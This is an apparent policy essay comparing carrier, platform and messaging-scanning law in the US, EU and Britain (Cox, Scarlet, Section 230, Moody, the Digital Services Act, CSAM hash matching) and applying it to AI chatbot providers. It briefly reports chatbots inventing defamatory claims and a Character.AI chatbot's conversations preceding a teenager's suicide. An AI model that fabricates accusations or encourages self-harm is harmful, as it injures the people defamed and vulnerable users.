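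Even the 2015 rules might not have covered AI companies. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider the rules in 2017, two of the judges who had upheld them explained that the rules applied only to providers that present themselves as neutral pathways to the whole internet. They would not cover a company that openly sold a filtered service, such as a family-friendly one. AI companies may fit this exception, because every major chatbot comes with a published list of things it will not do. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, went further in dissent and argued that the First Amendment protects an access provider's choices about what to carry.

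So the FCC almost certainly cannot make model providers common carriers by reinterpreting the 1996 Act, and after *Loper Bright* it could not count on judges to defer to its interpretation. But a service classified as an "information service" can still be a good candidate for a duty of neutrality. The category also includes broadband and text messaging, which mostly carry people's messages unaltered. Legislatures can also impose neutrality without the carrier label. California did so for access providers, and some of the bills the Congressional Research Service describes would have written basic net neutrality rules into federal law while keeping broadband out of the common-carrier category.

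I find no gap in that reply as an argument about policy.

 It does concede the legal point, though, because somebody would have to pass a new statute, as the supporters of AI neutrality propose.

### How access providers avoided liability

Telephone companies escaped blame for their customers' calls partly because they had to carry them. Access providers got similar protection without having to carry everything. In 1998 Congress created four "safe harbours" from copyright claims, one of them for companies that merely transmit data. Such a company doesn't have to take anything down, because the file has already passed through by the time a complaint arrives. It also doesn't have to monitor its network or look for infringement, but it must have and reasonably apply a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

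Cox Communications failed that last test. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent it more than 163,000 notices about customers sharing music files, according to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite warnings. Over the two years, it cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. An appeals court held in an earlier case that Cox had lost the safe harbour, and a jury then awarded Sony and the other companies $1 billion.

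On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers while knowing that they infringe is not enough to prove intent.

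Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting. She objected that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, since access providers now face no realistic risk of liability whether or not they act against infringers. Ochoa criticises the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no further contact with it after the sale, whereas Cox dealt with the same subscribers every month and could stop serving them.

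Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects lawyers to cite the case in disputes about AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it. But the case helps a model provider less than it helped Cox. If a chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics, the provider's own machine has made the copy, so the dispute may not be about a customer's infringement. Ochoa's objection also has more force here, because a model provider can refuse a single request, whereas Cox's main sanction was to disconnect a whole household. *Cox* is also a copyright case, so it does not decide whether a company was negligent when a user hurt somebody.

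### Europe's conduits and the ban on general monitoring

The European Union settled both neutrality and liability by legislation. A 2015 regulation requires access providers to treat all traffic equally, with exceptions for matters such as security and congestion, and forbids them to monitor the specific content of traffic in order to manage it. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) now governs liability. Article 4, headed "Mere conduit", protects a company that transmits information supplied by its users or gives them access to a network, provided it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. Courts and authorities can still order the company to end a particular infringement.

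Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Eduverse's *Liability exemptions and no general monitoring* reproduces the wording. The rule carries over a ban from a 2000 EU directive. The EU's Court of Justice applied that earlier ban in *Scarlet Extended v SABAM* (2011).

SABAM collects royalties for Belgian composers and other authors. It complained that customers of Scarlet, an access provider, were swapping music from its catalogue, and in 2007 a Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make this impossible. Scarlet appealed, and the Belgian appeal judges asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed such an order. The Court found that Scarlet would need to pick out the file-sharing traffic from all its customers' communications, find the files that contained SABAM's works,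 decide which sharing was unlawful, and block it. This would mean monitoring all its customers for an unlimited time, at Scarlet's expense.

The Court held that EU law ruled out the order because it would have created the general monitoring duty that the directive banned. The order would also have failed to balance copyright fairly against other fundamental rights, namely Scarlet's freedom to run its business and its customers' rights to data protection and to receive and send information. The judges noted that a filter might not tell lawful files from unlawful ones, since some works are free to use in one country but not in another. This risk of false positives existed even though SABAM could have supplied a list of exactly what to look for, and there is no such list for a classifier that searches for dangerous intentions.

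A model provider may not be able to rely on these rules, because the Act protects intermediaries, a term that covers conduits, caches (which keep temporary copies to speed up delivery) and hosts. Because a chatbot generates replies, it is not a conduit. Hosting covers information that a user provided, and the chatbot's replies do not clearly fit that description. A sensible reading would give the provider hosting protection for the user's half of a saved conversation and ordinary liability for the model's half.

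Whether a chatbot is an intermediary service affects privacy as well as damages. If it is not, its provider loses the protection of Article 4 and its users lose the protection of Article 8, so a government could argue that the Act does not prevent it from ordering providers to scan every conversation. *Scarlet* would still be an obstacle, because the Court relied on fundamental rights as well as on the directive. None of this stops a provider from choosing to monitor. Under Article 7, an intermediary does not lose its exemption merely because it investigates illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, though data protection law limits what it may inspect.

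### NebuAd, Phorm and the selling of web traffic

Access providers have also tried to make money by reading traffic. The internet moves data in packets, each with a header that gives its destination and a payload that holds the content. A network needs the header to deliver the packet. Deep packet inspection examines the payload too. Two advertising companies became notorious for it in 2008.

NebuAd, an American firm, placed equipment inside access providers' networks, recorded which pages customers visited and what they searched for, and used these records to choose advertisements. The providers took a share of the revenue. Embarq, a telephone and internet company, tried the system on customers in Gardner, Kansas, and disclosed it only in its online privacy policy. When Charter Communications announced a trial in May 2008, two senior members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, asked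 it to stop. Charter dropped the plan within weeks, other providers withdrew after congressional hearings, and NebuAd closed the next year.

Phorm offered a similar system in Britain. BT, the country's largest access provider, tested it on thousands of customers in 2006 and 2007 without telling them, and the trials came to light in 2008. British prosecutors decided not to bring charges, and BT shelved the system in 2009. The European Commission took action against the British government because British law allowed a company to intercept messages if it merely had reasonable grounds to believe people had consented. Britain removed that defence in 2011.

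Embarq's customers sued under the Wiretap Act, but a federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2012. The judges held that Embarq had seen no more of its customers' traffic than it always did in running its network, and that the Act did not let them sue it for helping NebuAd. Public anger and the threat of new laws had ended the business before any court ruled on it.

The classification of broadband also affected privacy. Telecommunications carriers have a statutory duty to protect customer data, and in 2016, while broadband was classified as a telecommunications service, the FCC required access providers to get permission before using or selling a customer's browsing history. Congress cancelled the rule in 2017 before it took full effect. In *Sixth Circuit Rejects FCC Authority Over ISPs* (2025), EPIC said it had expected the 2024 order to bring similar protection, probably including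 an end to sales of location data without consent, and called the order's defeat a significant blow.

Unlike NebuAd, AI companies have to process the text to answer it, and they monitor it partly to prevent harm. Preventing harm is a better reason to monitor than advertising, but it doesn't make up for poor disclosure. Few people in Gardner would have read Embarq's privacy policy, and most of the chatbots Christakis compared likewise disclose only in their policies that humans may read conversations. Encryption has since hidden the content of most web traffic from access providers, but model providers can still read what users send them.

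### The five answers for internet access

1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No federal duty applies in the United States. California and some other states forbid discrimination between websites and apps, as does the EU, but these rules protect traffic more than they guarantee anyone an account.
2. **May it read content?** In the United States, yes, to run or protect its service or with a customer's consent. The telephone rule against random monitoring covers only voice. EU law is stricter and generally requires consent for anything beyond running the network.
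3. **Must it read content?** No. The American safe harbour does not depend on monitoring, and Article 8 forbids a general duty to monitor in the EU.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** Generally not, although American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Rarely. After *Cox*, an American provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only in narrow circumstances, and an EU provider is protected while it remains a mere conduit.

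## Social media platforms, which choose what to carry

Access providers mostly deliver whatever their customers request. Facebook, YouTube and X store what people post, remove some of it, and decide which of the rest to show other users. American law shields them from most lawsuits over those posts even though they make these choices. Congress gave them that protection after a court penalised a company for moderating.

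### The bargain in Section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, wrote on its "Money Talk" bulletin board that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. Three years earlier a federal court had dismissed a similar claim against CompuServe, a rival, comparing the service to a library or bookshop. But Prodigy advertised itself as suitable for families, screened messages for offensive words, and appointed "board leaders" to enforce its guidelines. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, liable for libel just as a newspaper would be. An online service could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating at all.

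Congress reversed that result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Courts have read the first protection very broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a company keeps its immunity even after a victim reports a libellous post. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, which is why the record companies could sue Cox.

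Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what users post. Congress asked for little in return, though lawyers often call the law a bargain. Verdict's *Could Clarence Thomas Be Right About Twitter* (2021) points out that nothing in the Act obliges a platform to post anyone's material. Telephone companies are also protected from liability for what callers say, but they have to connect every caller, while platforms can ban users.

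### Justice Thomas and the laws of Florida and Texas

In April 2021 the Supreme Court disposed of *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a lawsuit about Donald Trump's blocking of critics on Twitter, because Trump had left office and Twitter had banned him. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote separately, and no other justice joined him. He was troubled that Twitter could remove a president from the whole site "at any time for any or no reason", while Trump could only keep a few people out of his comment threads.

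Thomas looked for a remedy in common carriage and public accommodations law, two old limits on a company's right to exclude people. Public accommodations law applies to businesses, such as theatres, that are open to the public but carry nothing. He noted that governments had sometimes given carriers favours, including immunity from some lawsuits, in exchange for their duties. He concluded that some platforms were arguably "sufficiently akin to common carriers" for legislatures to regulate them that way. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes and attacks this passage in *Deconstructing Justice Thomas' Pro-Censorship Statement in Knight First Amendment v. Trump*.

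Congress granted platforms immunity under Section 230 to encourage them to moderate, and a carriage duty would make them stop. Congress could change the law to make carriage a condition of immunity, but platforms could not fairly be accused of breaking the original bargain by moderating.

Florida and Texas passed laws within months of each other that limit how large social media platforms moderate content. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court's decision on both, describes them. Florida's law applies to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It forbids them to demote posts by or about political candidates, or to act against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. A platform that removes a post must send the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. Texas's law forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly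 users to block or demote anyone because of the viewpoint they express. The state's solicitor general explained that a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only those in favour of it.

The platforms' trade associations sued. The federal appeals court for Florida ruled that the state's restrictions were probably unconstitutional, but the one for Texas held that content moderation is "not speech".

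### What *Moody* decided and what it left open

In July 2024 the Supreme Court threw out both appeals rulings without finally deciding whether either law was constitutional. The associations had asked to strike down the laws as a whole, so the lower courts should have identified everything the laws covered and weighed the unconstitutional applications against the lawful ones. They had considered little beyond Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

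Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nonetheless explained why the Texas court was wrong about those feeds. The Court had long protected people who compile other people's speech into something of their own, such as a newspaper's opinion page or a parade. Facebook and YouTube do the same when they apply their published standards to decide which posts to show and how to rank them. Kagan thought it made no difference that they accept nearly everything, because excluding certain categories of posts is as much an editorial decision as carrying only those categories. Facebook, for example, removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021.

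Texas defended its law as a way to balance the views on social media platforms. The majority held that a state may not override a private speaker's choices for that reason. Kagan distinguished the rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because those rules protected broadcasters from the cable companies' control over access to viewers. A government has far more room to regulate competition than to adjust the mix of opinions.

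The majority did not rule on direct messages. Kagan suggested that passing a message from one person to another may involve too little editorial choice to create an expressive product. The majority also did not rule on feeds that respond only to what each user seems to like and apply none of the company's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that when a company writes an algorithm to delete posts it has decided to exclude, the algorithm carries out a human choice. She was less sure about a company that uses a language model to remove "hateful" posts and lets the model determine what counts as hateful.

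Lower courts have since used *Moody* both to block state laws and to let them stand. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) relied on *Moody*'s demand for detailed facts when it lifted an order against a Mississippi internet law. According to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time‑limit law for minors blocked* (2026), a federal court in Virginia built on *Moody* in February 2026 when it stopped the state from imposing daily time limits on minors. Yet in October an appeals court let Florida enforce its ban on accounts for children under 14, finding that the law probably restricts speech only in a "content-neutral manner", as the Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026) reports. Courts may therefore uphold rules about who may hold an account even where they would strike down rules about what a platform must show.

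Florida's original law is still in court. In June 2026, Judge Robert Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida refused to decide the case without a trial. His *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) nevertheless rejects the state's argument that algorithms choose what users see with no human involvement. Hinkle reasoned that people adopt the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the First Amendment covers feeds that human judgment and AI shape together. He added that a platform devoted mainly to keeping people engaged might have to accept regulation that other publishers could resist. He also saw a tension between Florida's effort to punish platforms for inconsistent decisions and its claim that an algorithm, which can hardly be inconsistent, made all of them.

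### Ohio's attempt to make Google Search a carrier

Ohio tried to reach a similar result without a new statute. In June 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare Google Search a common carrier, complaining that Google ranked results for its own profit. A judge let the suit proceed in 2022, but in August 2025 the trial court ruled for Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio AG's Suit to Regulate Search as Public Utility* (2025). Yost appealed and lost in June 2026.

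Under Ohio's test, a common carrier must transport other people's property or passengers and offer to serve everyone indifferently. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reproduces much of the judges' reasoning. The judges separated the user's query from what Google sends back. Even if Google had to accept every query fairly, Yost's complaint was about the results page, which Google assembles from its own index and ranks by its own judgment, and the judges wrote that "traditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport."

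That reasoning applies more strongly to a chatbot, because a model composes its reply, while a search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, mockingly predicts a second round of lawsuits about AI answers. Those suits would be weaker than Yost's on this first part of the test.

The judges' second objection applies less well to model providers. They said that courts traditionally ask whether a carrier's prices are reasonable, and that Google charges searchers nothing, so there was no price to review. But model providers sell monthly subscriptions and charge developers by the amount of text processed. A court or regulator could compare what two developers pay for the same service without judging the models' answers. The Ohio judges also distinguished their powers from a legislature's and accepted that concerns about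 Google's dominance might justify a narrow statute.

### Is a model's reply the company's own speech?

Together, *Moody* and the Ohio ruling give model providers a good defence against any law that dictates what their models must say. The large providers publish rules about what a model should refuse and how to handle contested subjects, and they train the model to follow them. A provider could compare these rules to Facebook's standards. Hinkle's reasoning would support the comparison, since people adopt the rules even though software applies them.

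The defence is weaker for a reply that no human policy influenced, because nobody at the company chose the particular words. Barrett's question about handing decisions to a language model is then hard to avoid. A law aimed at competition would also be easier to justify than one aimed at political slant, because Kagan treated the cable rules differently from the Texas law.

Winning this argument could weaken a provider's Section 230 defense in other cases. Section 230 protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a "blackout challenge" from a video the app recommended. The judges reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 doesn't cover them. Another appeals court was more protective of Facebook's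 algorithms in 2025. A chatbot company that calls each reply its own protected speech would find it even harder to attribute that reply to someone else.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model writes?

The statute's protection depends on who counts as an "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A model's owner seems to fit that definition. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that generative AI is valuable because it produces fresh text, so its makers can hardly claim that they only pass on other people's. Nor could they defend a false statement as a remix of training data if it did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior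 for generative AI*. Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* reports that the two members of Congress who wrote the section have also opposed extending it to chatbots.

The contrary view depends on the idea of a neutral tool, which users can turn to lawful or unlawful ends. Courts have kept websites immune when they offered such tools, and withdrawn immunity when the site itself contributed to what made the material unlawful. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that a generative tool for advertisers is neutral in this sense, because its output depends on the advertiser's request and it works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers.

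This argument is persuasive when the user supplies the harmful part, for instance by asking a model to correct the grammar of a libellous letter. It is much weaker when the model adds the harmful part, for instance when a user asks for a summary of a court case and the model includes an accusation that was not in the case.

Judges in California have begun to make that kind of distinction. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. But in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a case about fraudulent advertisements, the court refused to apply Section 230 at an early stage. It held that Meta would have no immunity if its tools had "literally" generated the images and text, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The court assumed for this ruling that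 the plaintiffs' account was true, so they still had to prove what the tools did.

AI companies have reasons not to ask courts whether Section 230 protects them. Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI won in 2025 on ordinary defamation law, without relying on Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that OpenAI saw no point in risking a bad precedent when it could win without one.

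Congress hasn't resolved the matter. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, Fortune (2025) reports. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defects in them. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended that Congress stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. That would help a company whose customer used a model to commit fraud, but it might not help a company whose chatbot had itself encouraged a suicide.

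### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, for negligence and for selling a defective product. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the conversations.

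Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, the argument TechFreedom relies on, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed, so Garcia could complain, for example, that the app did not properly check users' ages.

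The company in *Garcia* had not asked for dismissal under Section 230, so Conway did not have to decide whether to treat AI output as other people's content or as a company's product. Wondrasek's *Beyond Section 230* nevertheless presents the ruling as a choice between the two. Conway also left the speech question open for later evidence. The company and the family agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. *Garcia* still gave other families a way to plead their cases, and the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI by the end of August 2025.

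### Europe's hosts must act on what they know

European law gives platforms less protection than Section 230 does and is more specific about what they must do. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access. Article 16 requires every host to let people report illegal content electronically, and a sufficiently precise report can give the host the knowledge that ends its protection. An American platform that received the same report could remain immune under *Zeran*.

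The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require hosts to carry all lawful content, but Article 17 makes them explain most removals and account suspensions to the affected user. In 2022, the US appeals court that considered Florida's social media law thought a similar duty too burdensome for platforms that make millions of decisions a day. The largest platforms in Europe have had to comply with Article 17 since 2023.

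Article 18 also requires hosts to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. A host that becomes aware of information raising such a suspicion must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that may have already happened or are likely to happen, and the Act doesn't require the threat to be imminent. The host doesn't have to search for such information, because Article 8 rules out a general monitoring duty.

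This applies to chatbots only if their providers are hosts, and they host at most the user's half of a saved chat. Under the Act's preamble, the exemptions don't cover information that comes from the provider itself. Two German courts have already held AI companies responsible for their chatbots' output. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding. In November a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics.

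If the user's half of a saved chat counts as hosted information, then in a European version of the Florida sheriff's case, Article 18 would have required the company to tell the police once a reviewer had read the threats and suspected a real attack. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, a reviewer who found no imminent plan would still have had to ask whether a crime was likely. It is less clear whether a classifier's score alone makes a company "aware". A company that deletes each message immediately after answering might argue that it stores nothing at the user's request.

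Chatbots also come under the Act through their search functions. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is above the threshold of 45 million for the Act's strictest tier, in which companies must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society.

### Britain's gap for private chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services on which users can encounter one another's content, along with search engines and pornography sites. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it lets users share its output with other users, lets them publish characters they have built, or searches several websites. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person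 and does not search the web can fall outside the Act.

That gap became a political problem in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, where the images were circulating, but said it could not investigate their creation on the separate Grok service because of how the Act applies to chatbots. In February the government said it would close the gap and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content.

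A rule written for posts misses harms that start in a private conversation. Leaving private chats out has some logic, since they have no audience for a regulator to protect, but the person typing may be at risk, as Setzer was, or may use the chatbot to make something that later harms others. Extending the rule to every chatbot would bring regulation into exchanges that users regard as confidential, and the government would need to specify how much of them a provider must inspect.

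### Liability encourages inspection, and carriage limits refusal

A company that is liable for what its model writes has a strong reason to monitor the output. Because the model sometimes fails to refuse when it should, a cautious company will also run classifiers and keep logs to defend itself in court. The claims in *Garcia* also give companies a reason to learn users' ages, which usually means collecting more information about everyone.

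Liability that depends on actual knowledge can discourage monitoring, because a company may prefer not to look, as *Stratton Oakmont* showed. Ignorance is a poor defence in product liability, since a product can be defective whether or not its maker was watching. Negligence also covers what a company should have known, and plaintiffs are now testing whether it includes a duty to warn potential victims. American law on generated text is moving toward these standards, which will predictably lead to more monitoring even if no legislature requires it.

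A carriage duty would restrict the company's other safeguard, its power to refuse. Suppose a state required chatbots to answer every lawful question. Asking how much of a medicine is lethal is lawful, and a nurse may have a good reason to ask. But the company would also have to answer when it suspected that the user was a suicidal teenager, and if the teenager died, the family could sue over the answer. Telephone companies did not face this problem because the law excused them from liability for the calls it made them carry.

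A legislature could offer model providers the same exchange, but it would be bad for victims of defamation. A person defamed over the telephone can sue the caller. If a chatbot invents the libel, the victim may have nobody to sue except the company. This is a good reason to limit any duty to serve to accounts, prices and developer access, and to let providers decide what their models will say.

### The five answers for social media platforms

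1. **Must the provider serve everyone?** No. After *Moody*, an American state probably cannot make the major platforms show posts in their main feeds for the sake of political balance. EU law lets platforms remove lawful posts that break their terms but requires them to give reasons.
2. **May it read content?** Yes. Section 230 was designed to let platforms moderate, and *Moody* protects many of the choices they make when they do.
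3. **Must it read content?** Generally not, and the EU forbids a general duty. Britain expects some services to check publicly shared images against lists of known child abuse material.
4. **Must it report what it finds?** American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material. Hosts in the EU must also report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety.
5. **Is it liable for what users do?** Rarely in the United States, and in the EU only if it knows of illegal content and fails to act. Neither protection clearly covers text that a company's own model writes.

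## Scanning private messages for child abuse images

Most email and messaging services store messages on their servers in a form they can read. For more than a decade, large American companies have searched those messages for sexual images of children. This practice is the main precedent for searching private conversations at scale. The method works best on copies of pictures already known to be illegal, which make up very little of what people send to chatbots.

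### Matching known images

An analyst at a child-protection organisation first confirms that a picture shows abuse. Software then converts the picture into a hash, a string of numbers that works as a fingerprint. With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so an offender could easily evade detection. Companies therefore mostly use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes a picture or saves it at lower quality. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, shrinks the picture to a standard size, removes the colour, lays a grid over it and records how the brightness changes within each square. Companies receive a list of these hashes, so they don't need to hold the pictures.

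When a user attaches a photograph to an email, the provider's server computes the photograph's hash in the same way and measures how close it is to each hash on the list. If any is close enough, the server reports a match. An employee may then check the picture before the company removes it, closes the account and files a report. If there is no match, nobody looks at the photograph, and the scan reveals only that it isn't on the list.

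The European Commission's 2022 impact assessment put PhotoDNA's rate of false positives at no more than one in 50 billion. That figure covers errors in judging whether two pictures are the same, but the list of known abuse images that PhotoDNA checks against can also contain mistakes. EFF pointed out in 2022 that LinkedIn had matched files from 75 European accounts in the second half of 2021 and, after reviewing them by hand, confirmed abuse material in only 31.

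### New images and grooming

Hash matching cannot find a picture that no analyst has seen. To find new pictures, companies use classifiers trained on abuse images and innocent ones. The classifier gives each picture a score, and the company chooses the score at which it will act. A stricter setting means fewer false alarms but more missed images. Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software, told the Commission that its classifier could be set so that 99.9 per cent of the images it flagged were real abuse material. At that setting, it would find about 80 per cent of the abuse images in the test data.

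Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, is harder to detect because the evidence is in the conversation. An adult who asks a child to keep a secret, for example, may be planning abuse or may have an innocent reason. Software therefore looks for combinations of signs, such as a large age difference, requests for photographs and attempts to move the chat to another app. The Commission said Microsoft had reported 88 per cent accuracy for its tool, and explained that this meant reviewers would discard 12 of every 100 conversations it flagged. Microsoft's figure does not measure how many cases the tool missed.

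### American providers must report but need not search

Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a provider to report apparent child sexual exploitation as soon as reasonably possible after it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. Reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes them to police forces around the world. The duty covers abuse images, child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, but not other dangers such as threats to shoot somebody.

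The current U.S. Code sets fines of up to $850,000 for a large provider's first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. A separate section protects providers from most lawsuits over their reports. A company that is unsure about a picture therefore has good reason to report it.

Yet under subsection (f), titled "Protection of Privacy" in the U.S. Code (2022), a provider need not monitor its users or search for violations. A company that never scans breaks no law and will rarely have anything to report.

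One reason for this gap is constitutional. The blue-box case *Clegg* made clear that the Fourth Amendment can apply to a company's search if the government is involved in it. If Congress ordered every email company to search every message, a defendant could argue that the company had searched on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If a court agreed, it could exclude the pictures from the trial, and some offenders might go free. Courts have generally rejected this argument for voluntary scanning, because companies have their own reasons to keep abuse material off their services and the duty to report begins only after the search.

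Strong government encouragement may be enough to turn a company's search into a government search, even without an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol. It still treated the tests as government searches, because the rules removed legal obstacles to testing and showed that the government strongly favoured it. Critics of the EARN IT Act, a 2020 bill that would have exposed providers to more lawsuits over abuse images, argued that such pressure could also turn providers' scans into government searches and so endanger prosecutions. Congress has never required providers to scan private messages, so no court has ruled on such a requirement.

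### *Ackerman*, *Wilson* and who opens the file

Even when a company searches by choice, the government can go too far in examining what the company sends it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC without opening it, and an analyst there viewed all four. The appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch before he joined the Supreme Court, held that NCMEC was part of the government or at least its agent, because Congress had given it duties and powers that no private person has, including permission to receive images that are illegal for others to possess. The court also held that the analyst had searched further than AOL, which had only checked for a known picture. Ackerman's conviction still survived a second appeal in 2020 because the investigators had acted in good faith.

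In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's system found that four pictures Luke Wilson had attached to emails appeared to be the same as pictures Google's staff had earlier classified as child abuse images. Google reported the files without any employee looking at them, and a police officer opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that he needed one because opening the files showed him exactly what they contained, which he couldn't have learned from the match alone. The court overturned Wilson's conviction. Two other appeals courts had already allowed officers to open matched files without a warrant, but another agreed with the Ninth Circuit in 2024.

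Where courts follow *Wilson*, police need a warrant to open the file unless a company employee has already looked at it. Similarly, if a classifier flagged a chatbot conversation and sent it straight to the police, an officer who read it might be conducting a new search. Having an employee read it first reduces that legal risk but means that more of the company's staff read private conversations.

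### What reaches the CyberTipline

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). One report can cover many files, and several reports can concern the same picture, so the total is not a count of offenders or victims.

AI companies account for a growing share of reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon filed more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning data for training AI models, and those reports contained nothing the police could act on. Amazon said that the data came from third parties and that it lacked the details needed for a useful report (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The head of the CyberTipline called Amazon "an outlier".

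The reports from other sources show more about what users do. Over 7,000 were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and over 30,000 were about users who had tried to make them from something they uploaded. Another 12,000 or so were about abuse images in companies' training data. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form means different things depending on which company ticks it. The total of 1.5 million therefore does not measure how often people ask AI models for abuse images.

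OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier, according to TechStory. The company reports both uploads and requests. It attributed the rise partly to extra staff to review cases and to new features that accept images, so the increase does not show that misuse grew eightyfold.

### How many reports are mistaken?

Germany publishes some of the best figures on what happens to reports once police receive them. It received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, up from 55,635 in 2020, according to its interior ministry, federal police and child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025) and a BKA chart. Police found 106,353 of the 2024 reports relevant under German criminal law, so about 48 per cent were not, compared with about 50 per cent in 2023.

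These percentages don't measure the error rate of any scanning program, because some reports concern pictures that are illegal in the United States but lawful in Germany, and others begin with a complaint from a person. The figures also leave out messages that companies scanned but did not report. Still, each of the roughly 99,000 reports that proved irrelevant in 2024 brought somebody's files or messages to police attention.

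Irish figures are less encouraging. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed abuse material in 852, or about 20 per cent. Police classed 471 as false positives, and the other 2,869 were neither confirmed nor classed as false positives.

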